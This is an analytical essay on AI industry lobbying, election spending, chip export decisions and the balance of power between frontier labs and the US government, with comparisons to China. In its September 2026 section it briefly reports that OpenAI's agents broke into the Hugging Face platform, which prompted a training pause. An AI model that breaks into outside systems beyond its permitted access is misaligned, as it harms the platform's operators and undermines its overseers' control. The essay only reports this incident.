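In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. He finds that American companies encouraged this belief in their early 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to deployment and warned that American developers might have to move abroad if they couldn't get enough electricity.

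Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty release takes away. He disputes all three. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability. A rival that catches up within months gains the same dangerous abilities, and if each country drops its safeguards because the other might, both are worse protected.

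Votes on chatbot answers probably understate the American lead in the abilities that worry security officials most, such as hacking. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the leading American models in the July 2026 tests. Even if Abiri is right on all three points, he has shown only that the policy is mistaken, and officials can make a mistake without a company talking them into it. He infers influence partly from who benefits and partly from the similar wording of company filings and politicians' speeches, but the wording would also match if the companies had copied the politicians.

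Abiri finds a milder version of the same thing in Beijing. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing of generative AI services, but kept the content rules and security assessments. He thinks they did this for the sake of speed. He acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from speeches and successive drafts, so it is hard to know whether companies asked for the change.

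According to the AI Now Institute, industry figures have used the race argument since the mid-2010s, at first mainly to stop legislation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently the argument has also supported subsidies, public investment and export controls, which only a government can provide. OpenAI threatened to move abroad if it did not get enough government support, and has claimed that its right to train on copyrighted works is a security matter.

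Asking for support makes the companies more dependent on officials than asking to be left alone did. AI Now expects the Trump administration to want the industry to serve the state's interests more closely in return. It also calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for some companies, such as Nvidia and Oracle, which lost foreign customers because of the chip limits.

### Lobbyists, candidates and appointees

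OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own disclosures add up to $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to Nvidia's different accounting method. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

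Some of the growth in lobbying comes from young companies setting up Washington offices. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying budget and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The sums are also tiny for the companies. Nvidia declared $2.15 million for the third quarter, about what it takes in every two and a half minutes at its latest rate of revenue. A chief executive who can talk to the president in person has little need for a larger budget. A declared expense also doesn't show that any public decision changed, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

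The industry's election money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network of campaign committees funded by OpenAI's president and technology investors, wants lighter rules that are the same in every state. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent more than $20 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law, in a single Democratic primary in New York. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) reports that his supporters spent about $15 million, his opponents spent $8.3 million, and he lost by four points.

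By the same count, the side that wants stricter rules spent about $39 million on primaries and general elections together, and the other side about $34 million. A campaigner for AI regulation told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that isn't true of these election funds. The spending seems to have had little effect. Most of the Republicans whom AI committees backed in November lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

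People also move between the companies and the government. AI Now lists several officials who came from the industry, including David Sacks, the former White House AI czar; Michael Kratsios of the data company Scale AI, who runs the White House science office; and Jacob Helberg of the defence software company Palantir, whom Trump chose for a senior State Department post. In 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as reserve officers. Paul Nakasone moved the other way, joining OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he retired as head of the National Security Agency.

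An official who comes from the industry may not favour every company in it. Sacks, an investor, for example, gave the fullest public defence of the June order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models.

### Where companies win and where they lose

Companies have had their clearest successes with decisions that a few officials make in private, such as the reversals on H20 and H200 chip licences. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling, may be another example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and officials also pass cases to prosecutors when they become more serious. In November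 2026, during the scandal over Jensen Huang, Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted foreign companies.

The companies get their way less often when many people vote in public. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban had argued that America would lose the race with China without it. President Trump then pursued much the same aim by executive order. He told the Justice Department to form a team to sue over state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose rules counted as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Connecticut's governor still signed a broad AI law in 2026 that a technology trade group had asked him to veto.

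Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The company and the federal government wanted the same thing, so this example can't show which was leading.

Given public opinion, these results are harder to explain without company influence. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* cites a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A government that simply followed its voters would probably have restricted the industry more. But Trump may have resisted restrictions for his own reasons, including his belief that AI helps the stock market.

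When officials decide in private, companies have more influence but are also more exposed. An official who can grant a licence without explaining it can also charge for it or take it back. Nvidia got approval for its H200 sales this way, and the government imposed a 25 percent tariff on them. A company that has to persuade Congress is less likely to get exactly what it wants, but a favourable law is much harder to withdraw. Strong company influence and strong state control can therefore occur together.

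### Who pays, and who chooses?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count from the spring. The 2026 figure is more than forty times what the American government requested in the two budget lines in the table below, though the figures measure different things.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
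|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 plan | $725 billion | Data centres and chips worldwide, but also buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2024 | $109 billion in the US, $9.3 billion in China | Money from investors, without large companies' own spending |
| US request for civilian AI research, 2025 | About $3 billion | Grants and government laboratories, without purchases or secret work |
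| Pentagon request for AI and autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
| Chinese capital spending on AI, 2025 forecast | Up to $98 billion | Public and private money, with about $56 billion from government |

Abiri cites the investment figures for 2024. Bank of America's analysts forecast Chinese investment and expected the large internet companies to provide about $24 billion of it. If they were roughly right, four American companies spent about four times as much in 2025 as China's public and private sectors together, and the state paid for more than half of the Chinese investment. The split between public and private money is uncertain because state-owned companies and local funds invest alongside private ones.

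American public support for AI also exceeds these budget requests, because much of it comes through the tax system. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of chips cuts that year's tax by $2.1 billion. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $420 million in the first year. The total deduction is the same either way, so the company gains only by paying later. Officials get no say over the chips in return, as one would expect if companies influence the government.

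Officials also seem to play no part in most ordinary business decisions at American labs. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and charged half as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, an older model. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying subscribers within days because users complained. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion that year for a new lab that had not yet released a product. Inflection AI largely stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. The price wars and business failures in China are similar. The main known exceptions in the United States are the June order against Anthropic and the request that OpenAI limit its release of GPT-5.6.

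No leading American lab publishes the share of its revenue that comes from governments, but for Anthropic it is probably small. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which makes the agreement about 0.15 percent of revenue at most. Other public customers would have to pay Anthropic $550 million a year for governments to provide 1 percent. The Pentagon therefore couldn't hurt Anthropic much by cancelling the contract, which may be why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from military contractors too.

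The Chinese labs that have published accounts get their revenue from different sources. Zhipu earned more than four fifths of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own machines, a service that often appeals to ministries and state-owned companies. MiniMax earned over 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of that year, mostly from consumer apps. Officials could probably pressure Zhipu more than MiniMax by withholding orders, though either company would be in trouble without its registration.

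### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026 the leading labs asked for measures the president didn't want. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. As Abiri notes, Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

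Trump then used that argument against him. He wrote on 14 September that AI's only guardrail should be "a strong and smart (high IQ!) president", and claimed that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres benefited China, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Vice President JD Vance thought the companies' request for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was also unlikely to act before the November elections, except perhaps on electricity costs.

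The labs didn't get the rules they wanted, which counts against the theory that companies decide policy. The voluntary White House accord later that month gave them only outside auditors, a weaker version of one of Amodei's proposals. But the companies weren't united. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips during one. The outcome may have suited Meta and Nvidia, but that is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any decision would satisfy some company.

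If the state controls the labs and wants to beat China, we would expect the president to have refused, as he did, and to have objected when the labs slowed down on their own. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved a release planned for October. There is no public sign that officials told either company to resume, although the delays helped every competitor, including Chinese ones.

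Under ordinary regulation, officials would respond to the incidents by writing rules for every lab or enforcing existing law. They wrote no new rules, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae. Its investigation may have made the labs more cautious, so government pressure may have contributed to their pauses.

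Vance's suspicion is worth testing separately, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that small ones can't afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare almost every start-up. OpenAI's lobbying disclosures also mention antitrust protection for competitors that share information. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so a lab can slow down alone but needs the government's help to slow down together with its competitors. In September, the labs managed only to slow down individually.

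### Why each side needs the other

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists, explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how the success of private companies gives states power. Economic networks grow unevenly because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Companies build the resulting hubs for profit. A state can use a hub against other countries if it has jurisdiction over the hub and its laws let officials give the operator orders. It can collect information from everyone who uses the hub, or shut someone out. After 2001 the US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

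Nvidia, the large cloud companies and the frontier labs are hubs of this kind. The November chip rule collects information through monthly shipment reports, and the June order shut foreign customers out of two models. China has a hub too, because it processes most of the world's rare earth metals. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for some of them.

On this theory, a government has a strong reason to keep its companies successful, because a hub gives the government no power once foreigners stop using it. This gives the companies bargaining power. Huang can tell officials that losing Chinese customers means losing American influence, and the argument works best with the officials who most want that influence. But the labs are weaker hubs than SWIFT, because a customer whom Washington shuts out can download an open-weight model instead.

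Officials also depend on the companies for equipment, as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos during the Anthropic dispute suggests. They depend on the companies for economic growth too. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments look after business even without lobbying, because voters punish them when investment and jobs disappear. Trump made the same point when he told critics of AI not to "kill the Golden Goose". Four companies planning to spend $725 billion in a year must benefit from this treatment. A single lab benefits less, because its competitors would go on investing if officials turned against it.

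These large sums don't show who would win a conflict, because a company that benefits from a policy may also have lost the power to refuse it. OpenAI got a Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's refusal, and it probably wanted the work. But it also saw Anthropic penalized for refusing, and it can now expect a similar penalty if it ever refuses something. Its acceptance in February therefore can't show whether it would have dared to refuse.
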